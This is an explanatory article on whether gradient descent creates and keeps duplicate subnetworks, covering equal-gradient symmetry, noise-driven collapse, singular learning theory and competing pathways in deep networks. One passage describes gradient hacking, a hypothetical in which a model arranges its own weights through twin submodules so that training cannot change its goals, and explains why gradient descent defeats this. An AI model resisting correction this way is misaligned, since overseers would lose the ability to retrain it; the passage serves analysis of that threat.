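# Duplicate subnetworks in neural networks: does gradient descent produce and keep them?

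## What counts as a duplicate subnetwork

A duplicate subnetwork is a part of a neural network that computes the same, or nearly the same, result as another part of that network. Large networks have room for duplicates because they usually have many more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the training examples. Engineers can often delete parts of a trained network with little loss of accuracy, but the deleted parts weren't necessarily copies of the parts that stayed. Whether gradient descent, the standard training method, produces and keeps copies depends a good deal on what counts as a copy.

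### Units, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through several layers of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum to get its activation for that input. One common function, the ReLU, returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit's incoming weights multiply the numbers it receives, and its outgoing weights multiply its activation in the next layer. A subnetwork is any subset of weights and units that computes an identifiable intermediate or final result, so it can be a single unit or a block that spans many layers. A subnetwork's mechanism is what it does, described as a computation from inputs to outputs. Its consumers are the later parts of the network that take its activations as input.

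Training usually begins from random weights. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output layer back to the input, gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent then moves all the weights at once, a short way downhill:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Gradient descent updates a network by w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of all weights, ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss and η is the step size. Variants of the network never compete with one another. For a hidden unit that feeds a single output, the slope on each incoming weight is proportional to the unit's outgoing weight, and the slope on the outgoing weight depends on the unit's activations. If the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weights therefore do not change at that step, however useful the feature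 the unit detects.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them, so each vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

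Some of these layers are ordinary rows of units, and the others are attention layers, which consist of attention heads. A head computes how strongly each token should draw on each other token, then uses those strengths to mix information from the other tokens into the current token's vector. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of a layer run independently and that their outputs add. A pathway is a route from input to output, through a given head or past it, and each pathway makes its own contribution to the sum. This design allows two heads, or two layers far apart, to compute the same thing and add it twice.

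### Four kinds of duplicate

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how the kinds of duplicate differ. Suppose a camera supplies three inputs: p and q, the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and s, which is 1 when a lamp over the scene is on and 0 when it is off. Unit A has a weight of 1 on p and 0 on the other inputs, so its activation is p (brightness is never negative). Units A and B both detect a lit scene, but B's method varies across the cases below. The output is a weighted sum of the two activations.

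B is an exact copy of A when its incoming weights equal A's up to scale. If A has a weight of 1 on p and B has a weight of 2, B's activation is 2p on every input. With outgoing weights of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the output is 0.5p + 0.25 × 2p = p. Deleting B and raising A's outgoing weight to 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 leaves the output unchanged on every input. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for networks whose nonlinear function is a power, zʳ. If the deleted unit's incoming weights are λ times those of the remaining unit, then λʳ times its outgoing weights must be added to the remaining unit's. With a ReLU, the factor has to be positive, because a unit with a weight of −2 on p would be zero whenever A is active.

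Definitions of a duplicate differ. Jiang (2019), in *Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization*, calls two neurons duplicated only if their outgoing weights match as well, so A and B do not qualify. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) adds the condition that the original neuron's outgoing weight is not zero, since otherwise the neuron contributes nothing that could be duplicated. Kohn and colleagues also use "subnetwork" in a narrower sense, for a whole setting of the weights in which at least one unit is inactive or redundant.

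Ablation means replacing a component's activation (with zero, its average, or its value on another input) to see what changes. Setting B's activation to zero and adjusting nothing else reduces the output from p to p/2, so B is not a spare even though it is an exact copy.

Near-duplicates have almost the same activations on the data, whatever their weights. Suppose B reads q with a weight of 1, and both outgoing weights are 0.5. Neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs have nearly the same brightness, so a photograph with p = 2 and q = 2.1 gives activations of 2 and 2.1 and an output of 2.05, even though the two units share no incoming weight. If a speck of dust covers the second pixel (p = 2, q = 0), the activations become 2 and 0, and the output falls to 1. Whether two units are near-duplicates therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural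 Networks* (2026) defines two neurons as identical on a sample when their recorded activation signatures agree on every input in it. The definition excludes neurons that are never active or always active, because their signatures carry no information. Correlation is a weaker condition still, because two units may rise and fall together while their activations differ a good deal on any one input.

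Groups of units can also be near-duplicates when no single pair of units matches. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) measured the test accuracy of wide image classifiers after keeping only a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, with no retraining. Over part of the range of subset sizes, error fell with subset size by the same law as the error of whole networks falls with width. The omitted units therefore probably carried much the same information as the ones kept.

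A backup contributes little normally and more when another component is missing. Two units side by side in one layer cannot stand in this relation through their activations, because neither receives any signal about the other. So let B sit one layer later and read both p and A's activation, with weights of 1 and −1. Its activation is max(0, p − A), and the output is A + B. While A works, p − A is zero and B is silent on every photograph. Set A to zero by ablation and B's activation becomes p, so the output does not change at all. A comparison of activations on normal inputs would find nothing in common between the two units. (Later components often make up only part of the ablated component's direct effect, and that part goes by the name of self-repair.)

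The last kind is the parallel mechanism, a different computation that reaches the same answer and could suffice alone. Suppose the task is to say whether a scene is lit, and the network answers "yes" whenever its output exceeds 0.5. Let p be 0 in dark scenes and anywhere from 0.6 to 3 in lit ones. B now reads the lamp switch s, and both outgoing weights are 1. Either unit alone answers correctly on every such photograph. But in lit scenes B stays at 1 while A ranges from 0.6 to 3, and the mechanisms are different, since A measures light and B reads a switch. If the bulb is burnt out and the switch is on, A alone answers "no" and B alone answers "yes".

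These categories are based on different properties (weights, activations, response to damage, method of computation), so a pair can belong to more than one. The two-pixel pair would also count as a parallel mechanism if the task were the yes-or-no question. Researchers also use "redundant" in ways that fit none of the four. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a recurrent network, one that updates an internal state as it reads a sequence, trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Two states are enough for this, but the trained network had more, and an algorithm could merge the extra ones without changing the function. These are repeated states of one set of weights, so they are little evidence of whether the network contains two subnetworks for the task.

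### Layers that look alike because of a skip connection

In a fifth case, skip connections make layers look like duplicates when they are not. Many networks have these connections, which carry a layer's input forward and add it to the layer's output. The residual stream of a transformer is built from them. Suppose unit A has written its result into a running sum of two numbers, which is now (2, 0), and the next layer adds (0, 0.1), giving (2, 0.1). The two sums have a cosine similarity of about 0.999, where 1 means that two lists point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. But the next layer has computed nothing like brightness, and its own contribution has a similarity of 0 with A's.

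Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found this pattern in a 62-layer image network with skip connections. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, computes how similar each pair of test images is in one layer's activations, does the same for another layer, and compares the two sets of similarities. It ignores rotations and overall scale. Activations taken just after a skip connection rejoined the main branch resembled one another across the network, but activations from inside the blocks did not. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) replicated this result and attributed it to skip connections propagating a representation while each block modifies it in its own way.

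The effect is strong in transformers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that adjacent layers had similar activation vectors, and that the average similarity rose with model size. A search for recurring directions in such a model will therefore probably find the same direction at many layers, even if only one layer wrote it. For vision transformers, *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) provides a useful check, the ratio of the size of the vector entering a layer to the size of what the layer adds. When this ratio is high, the carried-forward part dominates any comparison.

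Layers can resemble each other even without skip connections. Kornblith and colleagues also built a plain convolutional network, which has no skip connections, at eight times its original depth, and more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer's output stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were passing information along without refining it. In spiking networks, whose units communicate by pulses, *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) reports that similarity returns nearly to 1 wherever a skip connection rejoins the main branch. The layers in one stage still resembled each other after the researchers removed that stage's skip connections.

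It is safer to compare what each layer adds to the running sum. Matching additions still need one more test, because a later layer can copy A's result from the running sum. If it does, setting A to zero removes both additions.

### Where the question comes from

Pruning removes weights or units from a trained network to make it smaller. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) compares two pruning results from 2019. Frankle and Carbin found sparse subnetworks that train well from their original starting weights but worse from fresh random ones. Liu and colleagues pruned whole structures and found that the remaining architecture can perform at least as well when trained from fresh random weights as when it inherits the old ones. Neither result shows whether the removed parts were duplicates, because parts that never did anything can also be removed without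 harm.

Duplicate subnetworks also matter for interpretability research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as studying how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour, to understand and control models more reliably. A researcher who disables a component and sees no change in behaviour may wrongly conclude that the component does nothing, when a backup or parallel mechanism has compensated for its loss.

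The question of evolution and gradient descent comes from *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. The post discusses gradient hacking, a hypothetical in which a model arranges its own weights so that training cannot alter its goals. It describes a network with two identical submodules and a function that combines them. The function passes their output through when they agree and produces zero or nonsense when they differ. Under evolution, this design would protect the submodules, because random mutations almost never change both in the same way and any variant with a mismatch performs badly. Gradient descent changes both together, and the post points to a proof that no combining function, under modest constraints, can prevent this.

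Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, finds that a simple algorithm of mutation and selection follows the gradient on average in the limit of small mutations, behaving like gradient descent with noise and a capped step size. How differently the two methods treat the twin submodules therefore depends on the size of the mutations and on how abruptly the output collapses when the submodules differ.

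### Four questions and the evidence for each

Arguments about duplicates often mix up four questions. The first is whether duplicates can exist, and they can. Splitting any hidden unit into two, each with the original's incoming weights and half its outgoing weights, gives a wider network that computes the same function.

Random starting weights almost never coincide, so exact duplicate subnetworks would have to form during training. Jiang conjectures that this is very unlikely in large networks because a copy uses up degrees of freedom and generally leaves the loss higher. He supports the conjecture with an argument but no experiment, and it covers only exact copies.

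Jiang observes that neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical gradients and so remain duplicates. But a pair can stay equal while what it computes changes, as the forum post predicts for the twin submodules. Saying that training "keeps" duplicates may therefore mean that the copies stay equal to each other or that they keep the same mechanism, and Jiang's argument supports only the first.

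It also matters whether the network uses more than one copy. Wang constructed ReLU networks whose units all start with the same feature and the same contribution to the output, varying only the ratio between each unit's outgoing and incoming weights. In one version, all the units end up sharing the learned feature. In another, a single unit learns it and the outgoing weights of the others shrink to zero. Their incoming weights do not, so they still respond to inputs but have no effect on the output. Both networks converge to the same predictions, so their behaviour alone would not reveal this difference.

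The evidence comes from five kinds of work, and the table shows what each can establish. In one kind, circuit searches, researchers look for a set of components and connections that is sufficient for a given behaviour.

| Evidence | Can duplicates exist? | Does training create them? | Does training keep them? | Does the network use more than one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of training dynamics | Yes | Yes, under its assumptions | Yes, under its assumptions | Yes, under its assumptions |
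| Experiments on small networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ablation |
| Measurements on trained networks | Yes, for exact copies and near-duplicates | Only by comparison with the untrained network | Only with snapshots taken during training | Weakly, from outgoing weights |
| Ablation studies | Yes, for backups and parallel mechanisms | No | No | Yes |
| Circuit searches | Yes, for parallel mechanisms | No | No | In part: a circuit that suffices may not be the one normally at work |

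## What the mathematics says about exact copies

The theory of training dynamics gives the firmest answers about exact copies, and a network with two hidden units is enough to derive most of them:

f(x) = a₁ s(w₁·x) + a₂ s(w₂·x)

Here x is the input, w₁ and w₂ are the units' incoming weights, a₁ and a₂ are their outgoing weights, s is the nonlinear function, and w·x is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs.

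### Equal weights get equal gradients

Let r be the slope of the loss with respect to the output f. For one training example, the chain rule gives

slope on aᵢ = r s(wᵢ·x)

slope on wᵢ = r aᵢ s′(wᵢ·x) x

where s′ is the slope of s. Both units feed the same output, so they share the same r. If w₁ = w₂ and a₁ = a₂, every slope for unit 1 equals the matching slope for unit 2. A training step then changes both units by the same amount, and the same reasoning applies to the next step, whatever the step size and whichever examples it uses.

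Suppose two ReLU units receive the input (1, 1), and each has incoming weights (1, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The network's output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, then r, the output minus the target, is −1. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 changes both units' incoming weights to (1.05, 0.05) and their outgoing weights to 0.6.

Equal incoming weights are not enough. With outgoing weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the output is still 1 and r is still −1, but the slope on each unit's incoming weights is proportional to its own outgoing weight. The same step gives incoming weights of (1.06, 0.06) and (1.04, 0.04). These lists no longer point in the same direction, so the units have stopped being copies even up to scale. The outgoing weights both rise by 0.1, which leaves the gap between them as wide as before, and the gap keeps driving the incoming weights apart.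 (The unit with the larger outgoing weight also learns faster, and competition between unequal pathways starts from this head start.)

Scaled copies separate too. In the ReLU pair with activations of p and 2p and outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the second unit's incoming weights are twice as large and their slopes are half as large, so they change a quarter as fast in relative terms. Unless the gradient happens to point along the existing weights, the two directions diverge. Gradient descent therefore preserves fewer pairs than the term "exact copy" covers. The incoming weights must match and so must the outgoing ones. (For an odd function such as tanh, a pair in which all of one unit's weights are the negatives of the other's is equally stable.)

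Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. The swap acts as a reflection in the space of all weights, and the settings where the two units are identical lie on the mirror's surface. Because the loss is the same on both sides of the mirror, its slope perpendicular to the surface is zero everywhere on the surface.

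Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call such a surface an invariant set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, cannot move the weights out of the set once they are in it. A layer with k units has one such set for each pair of units, or k(k − 1)/2 in all, which is 499,500 for a layer of 1,000 units. Dead units form another family of invariant sets. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero and s(0) = 0, all its slopes are zero and it stays dead. Skip connections make the requirement for exact copies stricter, because the units at both ends of the connection have to match.

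### Splitting a unit multiplies the critical points

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which every slope is zero, so gradient descent stops there. If a network with one hidden unit, a s(w·x), is at a critical point, then the averages of r s(w·x) and r a s′(w·x) x over the training examples are both zero.

The unit can be split into two units that both have incoming weights w and have outgoing weights λa and (1 − λ)a, where λ is any number. The output stays the same on every example, and so does r. The slope on each outgoing weight is the first average, which is zero. The slopes on the incoming weights are λ and 1 − λ times the second average, which is also zero. Every value of λ therefore gives a critical point of the wider network, so one critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of them. At λ = 0.5 the two units contribute equally to the output, and at λ = 3 they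 have outgoing weights of 3a and −2a, so their contributions partly cancel.

These points need not all be of the same type. Pull the two units apart by setting w₁ = w + (1 − λ)δ and w₂ = w − λδ, where δ is a small list of numbers. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and what remains changes the loss by

½ λ(1 − λ) × the average of r a s″(w·x)(δ·x)²

where s″ is the curvature of s. The average does not depend on λ, but the factor λ(1 − λ) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. If the narrow network was at a strict local minimum and the average is positive for every δ, all the splits with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima as well. The splits with cancelling outgoing weights are then saddle points, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If the sign of the average varies with δ, every split except λ = 0 and λ = 1 is a saddle point. So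 an extra unit doesn't always give gradient descent a way out of a poor solution. (The formula requires a smooth s, which rules out the ReLU.)

Fukumizu and Amari analysed this structure in *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons* (2000). Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, credit that paper and later work by Amari and colleagues with showing that such regions cause plateaus, long stretches of training with almost no progress. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predictions change when the weights move slightly in each direction, degenerates near these regions. With two identical units, moving outgoing weight from one to the other doesn't change the predictions, and pulling the units apart has only a second-order effect.

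The slope that separates two nearly identical units is proportional to the distance between them, so separation starts very slowly. If the distance starts at 0.001 and grows by 1 per cent a step, it reaches 0.1 after about 460 steps and 1 after about 690. The improvement in the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the improvement by step 460 is only about 1 per cent of the improvement by step 690. The loss curve looks flat for most of that period.

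### Gradient noise can pull different units together

With a smooth loss and infinitesimally small steps, units that start different can approach each other but cannot become exact copies in a finite time. A path in the invariant set, where the units are exact copies, stays there both forwards and backwards in time, so a path that reaches the set must have started in it.

Whether training produces new copies depends on what draws the weights towards them. Jiang's conjecture that new copies are rare assumes that no update raises the loss much, but Chen and colleagues find that the noise in SGD can draw the weights towards an invariant set even when the loss is higher there.

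When two units are identical, every batch of examples updates them equally, so random variation between batches cannot separate them. When they differ slightly, each batch moves them apart or together by an amount proportional to the difference. If, for example, each step multiplies the difference by 1.6 or by 0.5 with equal odds, the average factor is 1.05, so the mean difference grows by 5 per cent a step. But one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 0.8, so in a typical run it shrinks by a fifth every two steps. The mean grows because the difference becomes very large in a few runs.

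In one dimension, Chen and colleagues prove an exact condition. Let θ be the distance from the invariant set, L the loss and D the strength of the noise. The set attracts the weights if

L″(0) + ½ D″(0) > 0

and fails to attract them if the sum is negative. The first term is the curvature of the loss at the set, and the second measures how quickly the noise grows away from it. D is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so large steps and small batches strengthen the attraction. The curvature can be negative, which means that the set can attract the weights even from the top of a hill in the loss.

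One example has the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², with minima at θ = ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With added noise of strength ζθ, θ spends most of its time near the minima when ζ² is small compared with μ. When ζ² exceeds 2μ, θ collapses to the local maximum at zero.

For many dimensions, Chen and colleagues give a condition that guarantees attraction, but none that rules it out. All these results describe a continuous-time approximation of SGD, and Chen and colleagues leave the extension to real, discrete updates for future work.

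They also prove a condition for the death of a single unit with one input and one output, when random noise of strength ζ perturbs the training labels and the step size is η. Zero weights attract the unit if

½ s′(0) η ζ² > |Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ²

The right-hand side measures how strongly the inputs predict the targets. A unit can therefore die when its signal is weak compared with the noise, even if it could have reduced the loss.

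For identical units, they offer an experiment but no such theorem. They trained a network of the two-unit form above on standard Gaussian inputs, using gradient descent on the squared error and adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step. The weights of the two units became identical during training. A larger step size made this happen faster, up to a critical value beyond which it stopped happening. More label noise also strengthened the attraction, up to a threshold. The one-dimensional condition has no such upper limit, so it does not explain why the collapse stops. The continuous-time approximation may fail when the steps are large.

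The experiment shows that units with different starting weights can merge, but it used a single toy network with artificial noise. Chen and colleagues measured trained image classifiers and found clusters of nearly identical units.

Units that merge may not stay merged, because the condition for merging depends on the step size, which engineers usually reduce during training. Chen and colleagues show this for linear networks (which have no nonlinear function), where the noise completely suppresses weak patterns in the data. After the step size is cut, the invariant set starts to repel some of these patterns and the network begins to learn them. The closer the weights are to the set, the longer the escape takes. If the same holds for identical units, a long period of large steps would leave near-duplicates that separate slowly or not at all before training ends.

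### Cloned units and continued learning

Networks that learn one task after another often lose the ability to learn new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. Joudaki and colleagues attribute part of it to cloned units. If training on early tasks leaves the weights in an invariant set, the gradients for every later task point along that set, whatever the new data, so the network can no longer use all its units independently.

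Gradient descent can provably preserve clones even when their weights differ. Suppose two clones, h₁ and h₂, feed two units, u₁ and u₂, in the next layer. The weights into u₁ are 3 from h₁ and 1 from h₂, and the weights into u₂ are 1 from h₁ and 3 from h₂. Since h₁ and h₂ have the same activation, u₁ and u₂ both receive four times that activation, so they are clones too. The outgoing weights of h₁ and h₂ also add up to 4 each. If u₁ and u₂ are equally placed with respect to the layers above, all four connections have the same gradient, so each weight changes by the same amount and the sums remain equal. Only the total weights between groups of clones have to match, so a comparison of individual incoming weights would miss the pair u₁ and u₂.

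To test the theorem, Joudaki and colleagues trained a five-layer image classifier for 20 epochs (passes through the training images), doubled its width by cloning every unit, and trained the result for another 500 epochs. The clones continued to match under both plain SGD and Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. A layer of the doubled network has four times as many weights as the original, but the four connections between any two pairs of clones all get the same slope, so training can change the weights in only as many independent directions as before.

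One step of random noise, 0.01 times the size of the gradient, was enough to make the clones start to separate. Dropout, which switches off random units at each step, also separated them, because it often disables one clone and leaves the other active. Vision transformers also left the set of weights with identical clones after a small disturbance, but stayed close to it.

The noise that separates clones is different from the noise found to pull units together. Batch noise and label noise reach both clones through the same error signal, so identical clones receive identical noise. Joudaki and colleagues add independent noise to each weight's slope, so even matching clones receive different noise. Dropout also affects the two clones differently because it drops units independently. Joudaki and colleagues list weight decay (a training penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights) as a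 possible way out of their larger set, but it shrinks identical weights by the same factor and so cannot separate two units whose weights all match.

Joudaki and colleagues also looked for clones that arise without being planted. They trained four types of network on a sequence of 40 tasks, each with five classes of images. As training went on, dead or near-duplicate units became more common and accuracy on new tasks fell. They counted two units as duplicates when the cosine similarity of their activations exceeded 0.95, so most of these pairs were probably not exact clones, and the theorem does not imply that they are trapped. In another experiment, they switched a network with these problems to continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps resetting little-used units to fresh random weights. Its activations became more varied again and its loss fell. Because the resets affect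 dead units as well as duplicates, we can't tell from this recovery how much harm the duplicates had done.

Their explanation of how clones arise is weaker than their proof that clones persist. They show that a nonlinear layer reduces correlations between units unless those correlations are 0, 1 or −1. They argue that late in training, when the activations settle into a few directions, correlations should move towards those three values, and that a correlation of 1 between two units amounts to duplication. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs to the nonlinear function and does not model gradient descent, so it identifies which correlations could be stable but does not show that training reaches them.

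### Why singular learning theory favours redundant units

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It asks which settings a Bayesian learner would prefer, that is, one that weighs every setting by how well it explains the data. Roughly, the learner minimises

n L + c log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss, and c is the local learning coefficient. A small c means that the loss stays low over a relatively large volume around the setting, so random weights are more likely to land there. Duplicates reduce c because they allow the weights to move in more directions without changing the function.

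Kohn and colleagues relate c to the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. If the loss rises quadratically around the setting, c is half that number. The two-unit network with two inputs and s = tanh has six weights. When the two units differ, changes to the six weights usually have independent effects, so c is 3. When the units are identical, only three of these effects are independent, which would give c = 1.5.

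But the loss around identical units does not rise quadratically in every direction. Pulling the units apart changes the output only at second order, so when the network fits the data, it changes the squared error only at fourth order. The true c is above 1.5. It cannot exceed 2.5, because one of the six directions (moving outgoing weight from one unit to the other) changes nothing, so identical units are still favoured, but by a smaller margin.

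The preference for a lower c has little effect when the duplicate reduces accuracy. With 10,000 examples, log n is about 9.2, so lowering c by 1 offsets an increase of about 0.0009 in average loss. With a million examples, it offsets an increase of only 0.000014. The theory therefore mainly predicts which setting is preferred among those that fit the data almost equally well. Dead units also lower c, so the theory does not favor duplicates in particular.

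It also describes a Bayesian learner, and gradient descent need not behave like one. Kohn and colleagues partly link the two. Gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction that leaves the function unchanged to first order, and redundant units add more such directions, which constrains the path of training nearby. They call this an indication of a bias, but they do not analyze how training proceeds over time.

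Kohn and colleagues (2026) study networks whose activation function is a high enough power zʳ. For ordinary settings of the weights, the function the network computes determines all the weights, up to reordering and rescaling the units. If a unit is redundant or inactive, the weights can change in further ways without affecting that function. If the unit's layer receives activations from 100 units and feeds 50, there are at least 49 additional dimensions of such changes. It was already clear that redundant units produce degenerate points. They prove the converse, that in these networks the architecture produces no other degenerate points.

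The proof requires a very high activation power r. The condition is r > 9(D(D − 1))^(ℓ − 1), where D is the largest width after the input and ℓ is the number of layers of weights. This means r must exceed 18 for two layers of weights and a width of 2, and 72,900 for three layers and a width of 10. Networks in use have very different activation functions, so the result is an idealized model of how redundancy relates to degeneracy and doesn't directly describe those networks.

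### Two submodules and a combining function

The 2021 argument about twin submodules extends the equal-gradient result from single units to larger parts of a network. Let f₁ and f₂ be the submodules' outputs, and let C(f₁, f₂) be the function that combines them and collapses when they differ.

To stop gradient descent from changing either submodule, C would need both its partial derivatives, ∂C/∂f₁ and ∂C/∂f₂, to be zero wherever f₁ = f₂. Define g(x) = C(x, x), the output when both submodules produce x. By the chain rule,

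g′(x) = ∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂ = 0

for every x, so g is constant. Submodules that agree would then have no influence on the output at all, whatever value they agreed on. Conversely, if their common value does affect the output, at least one of the derivatives is not zero somewhere. If C also treats its two inputs alike, the derivatives are equal, and identical submodules get identical updates and change together. Without that symmetry they may come apart. The function C = f₁, for example, updates only the first submodule.

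The proof requires C to be continuous and to have derivatives almost everywhere. A function with steps can block gradients, but a single submodule is enough to do this, so duplication adds nothing. The proof also covers only first-order effects. If changing either of two weights alone has no first-order effect, changing both has none either, but a larger joint change may still matter, as with the product of two weights that are both zero. Gradient descent leaves both weights at zero, just as it fails to revive a dead unit.

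A concrete C shows how little the collapse matters to the gradient:

C = m exp(−k(f₁ − f₂)²)

where m is the average of f₁ and f₂. With k = 10,000, a mismatch of 0.01 reduces the output to 37 per cent of m. Yet at f₁ = f₂ both derivatives are exactly ½, and they would be ½ for any k. If the output is too low, gradient descent raises f₁ and f₂ together.

Suppose instead that random mutations shift each submodule's output independently by around 0.1 from a starting value of 1. The typical mismatch is about 0.14, which reduces the combined output to almost nothing, so selection would reject nearly every variant. Much smaller mutations behave differently, in keeping with Whitelam's result. With shifts of about 0.00001, the average typically moves by 0.000007, while the mismatch lowers the output by only about 0.000002, so favourable shifts can survive and the pair can move.

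One objection is that the argument holds only when the submodules agree exactly, and that they never do in real training. If the output in the example is 1, the target is higher (r = −1), and gradient descent adjusts f₁ and f₂ directly, then a step of size η multiplies any mismatch between them by 1 − 40,000η. The mismatch shrinks only if η is below 0.00005, and at that step size the output needs about 40,000 steps to rise by 1. With η = 0.01, each step multiplies the mismatch by about −400, so a rounding error of 0.00000001 would grow past the point of collapse in three steps. If the output is too high (r = 1), a mismatch lowers the loss, so gradient descent drives the submodules apart.

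The effect of step size depends on the shape of the surface on which the submodules agree. If they have identical weights, the surface is flat, because it is defined by linear equations that set each weight equal to its twin. A straight step along a flat surface stays on it, however large the step. If the submodules reach the same output with different weights, the surface is generally curved, and every step leaves it slightly. Gradient descent then has to take tiny steps, unless C tolerates small mismatches. Joudaki and colleagues make the same distinction between flat and curved sets. Their clones stayed together through 500 epochs of plain SGD, so rounding errors do not always separate identical units, but those networks had no steep combining function to amplify such errors.

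## Whether training favours one pathway or several

Two identical copies get identical gradients, but random starting weights make parallel parts of a network slightly unequal. Training can widen or close this gap, depending mainly on the depth of the parts and the size of the training steps. Deep linear networks, which have many layers and no nonlinear function, are simple enough to analyse exactly.

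Suppose several parallel pathways connect one input to one output. Each is a chain of L weights, all equal to w, so it multiplies its input by its strength, s = w^L. If the input is 1, the network's output is the sum of the strengths. The target is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the error e is the target minus the output.

### How depth amplifies a head start

The slope of s with respect to any one of its weights is w^(L−1). With very small steps, each weight therefore grows at the rate e·w^(L−1). All L weights contribute to the growth of s, which gives

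ds/dt = L · w^(L−1) · e·w^(L−1) = L s^(2−2/L) e

Dividing a pathway's growth rate by its strength s gives its relative growth rate, L s^(1−2/L) e, where e is the same for every pathway. At L = 2 this is 2e for every pathway, so the ratio between any two strengths never changes. Above L = 2, a stronger pathway has a higher relative growth rate, so the ratio of its strength to a weaker pathway's increases.

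The growth law also shows how far the lead can widen. For L above 2,

d/dt s^(2/L−1) = −(L−2) e

The right-hand side does not contain s, so s^(2/L−1) falls by the same amount in every pathway. The difference in this quantity between two pathways therefore stays fixed throughout training.

If two pathways start with strengths of 0.0011 and 0.0010 and L = 10, the two quantities whose difference is conserved start at 232.7 and 251.2. Both fall by the same amount during training, so when the first reaches about 1, the second is still at 19.5. The strengths are then about 0.975 and 0.025, so the output matches the target, e is zero and both pathways stop growing. The pathway that started 10 per cent stronger ends with 97.5 per cent of the total strength.

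| Depth L | Final split from 0.0011 and 0.0010 | Final split from 0.00011 and 0.00010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 / 48 | 52 / 48 |
| 3 | 67 / 33 | 81 / 19 |
| 4 | 85 / 15 | 97 / 3 |
| 10 | 97.5 / 2.5 | 99.7 / 0.3 |

Smaller starting strengths make the split more extreme because the pathways have further to grow before the error disappears. The effect of depth is limited, however, and with the larger starting strengths even an infinitely deep pair of pathways would end with a split of about 98.9 to 1.1.

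Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks with Multi-Pathway*, give the ratio of two pathways' growth rates as (s₁/s₂)^(L−1). The update rule in their appendix shows that this exponent applies to the individual weights in each layer. For pathway strengths, the exponent is 2 − 2/L, which never exceeds 2. In the ten-layer example, the stronger pathway therefore starts out growing 1.19 times as fast as the weaker one, rather than the 2.4 times implied by the published formula, and this small advantage compounds into the large gap at the end.

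### Winner-takes-all in wide networks

A real network has to learn many patterns at once. For a linear network, singular value decomposition splits the required map from inputs to outputs into independent patterns, each with its own target strength. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) shows that in wide networks with random starting weights, each pattern has a strength in each pathway, and these strengths grow according to that pattern's own small set of equations. The pathways therefore compete for each pattern separately, and different patterns can end up in different pathways.

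Shi and colleagues' pathways start from different values than the chains above. After a change of coordinates, every layer of a pathway starts close to 1 except the last, which starts close to 0. The random differences between pathways shrink as the layers get wider and vanish at infinite width, where all pathways of equal depth start from the same state and follow the same equations, so they share every pattern evenly. At any finite width, small differences remain, and depth amplifies them. For patterns with a large target strength, Shi and colleagues show that the same difference is conserved as in the chains, but only approximately.

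Experiments tested the prediction on two-pathway networks with 1,000 units per layer, 8 inputs and 15 outputs. At depth 2, the pathways divided the patterns more or less evenly, though any division of the units into two pathways is arbitrary when there is only one hidden layer. The division was already uneven at depths 3 and 4, and by depth 7 each of the strongest patterns was in only one pathway. Changing the random initialization changed which pathway got which pattern. Networks with ReLU and tanh units showed the same trend.

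These simulations don't test the prediction of even sharing at infinite width. Shi and colleagues kept the spread of the starting weights fixed instead of scaling it down with layer width, which they note makes the initial fluctuations larger and strengthens the effect. A wide network with scaled weights could be much closer to an even split at the same depth.

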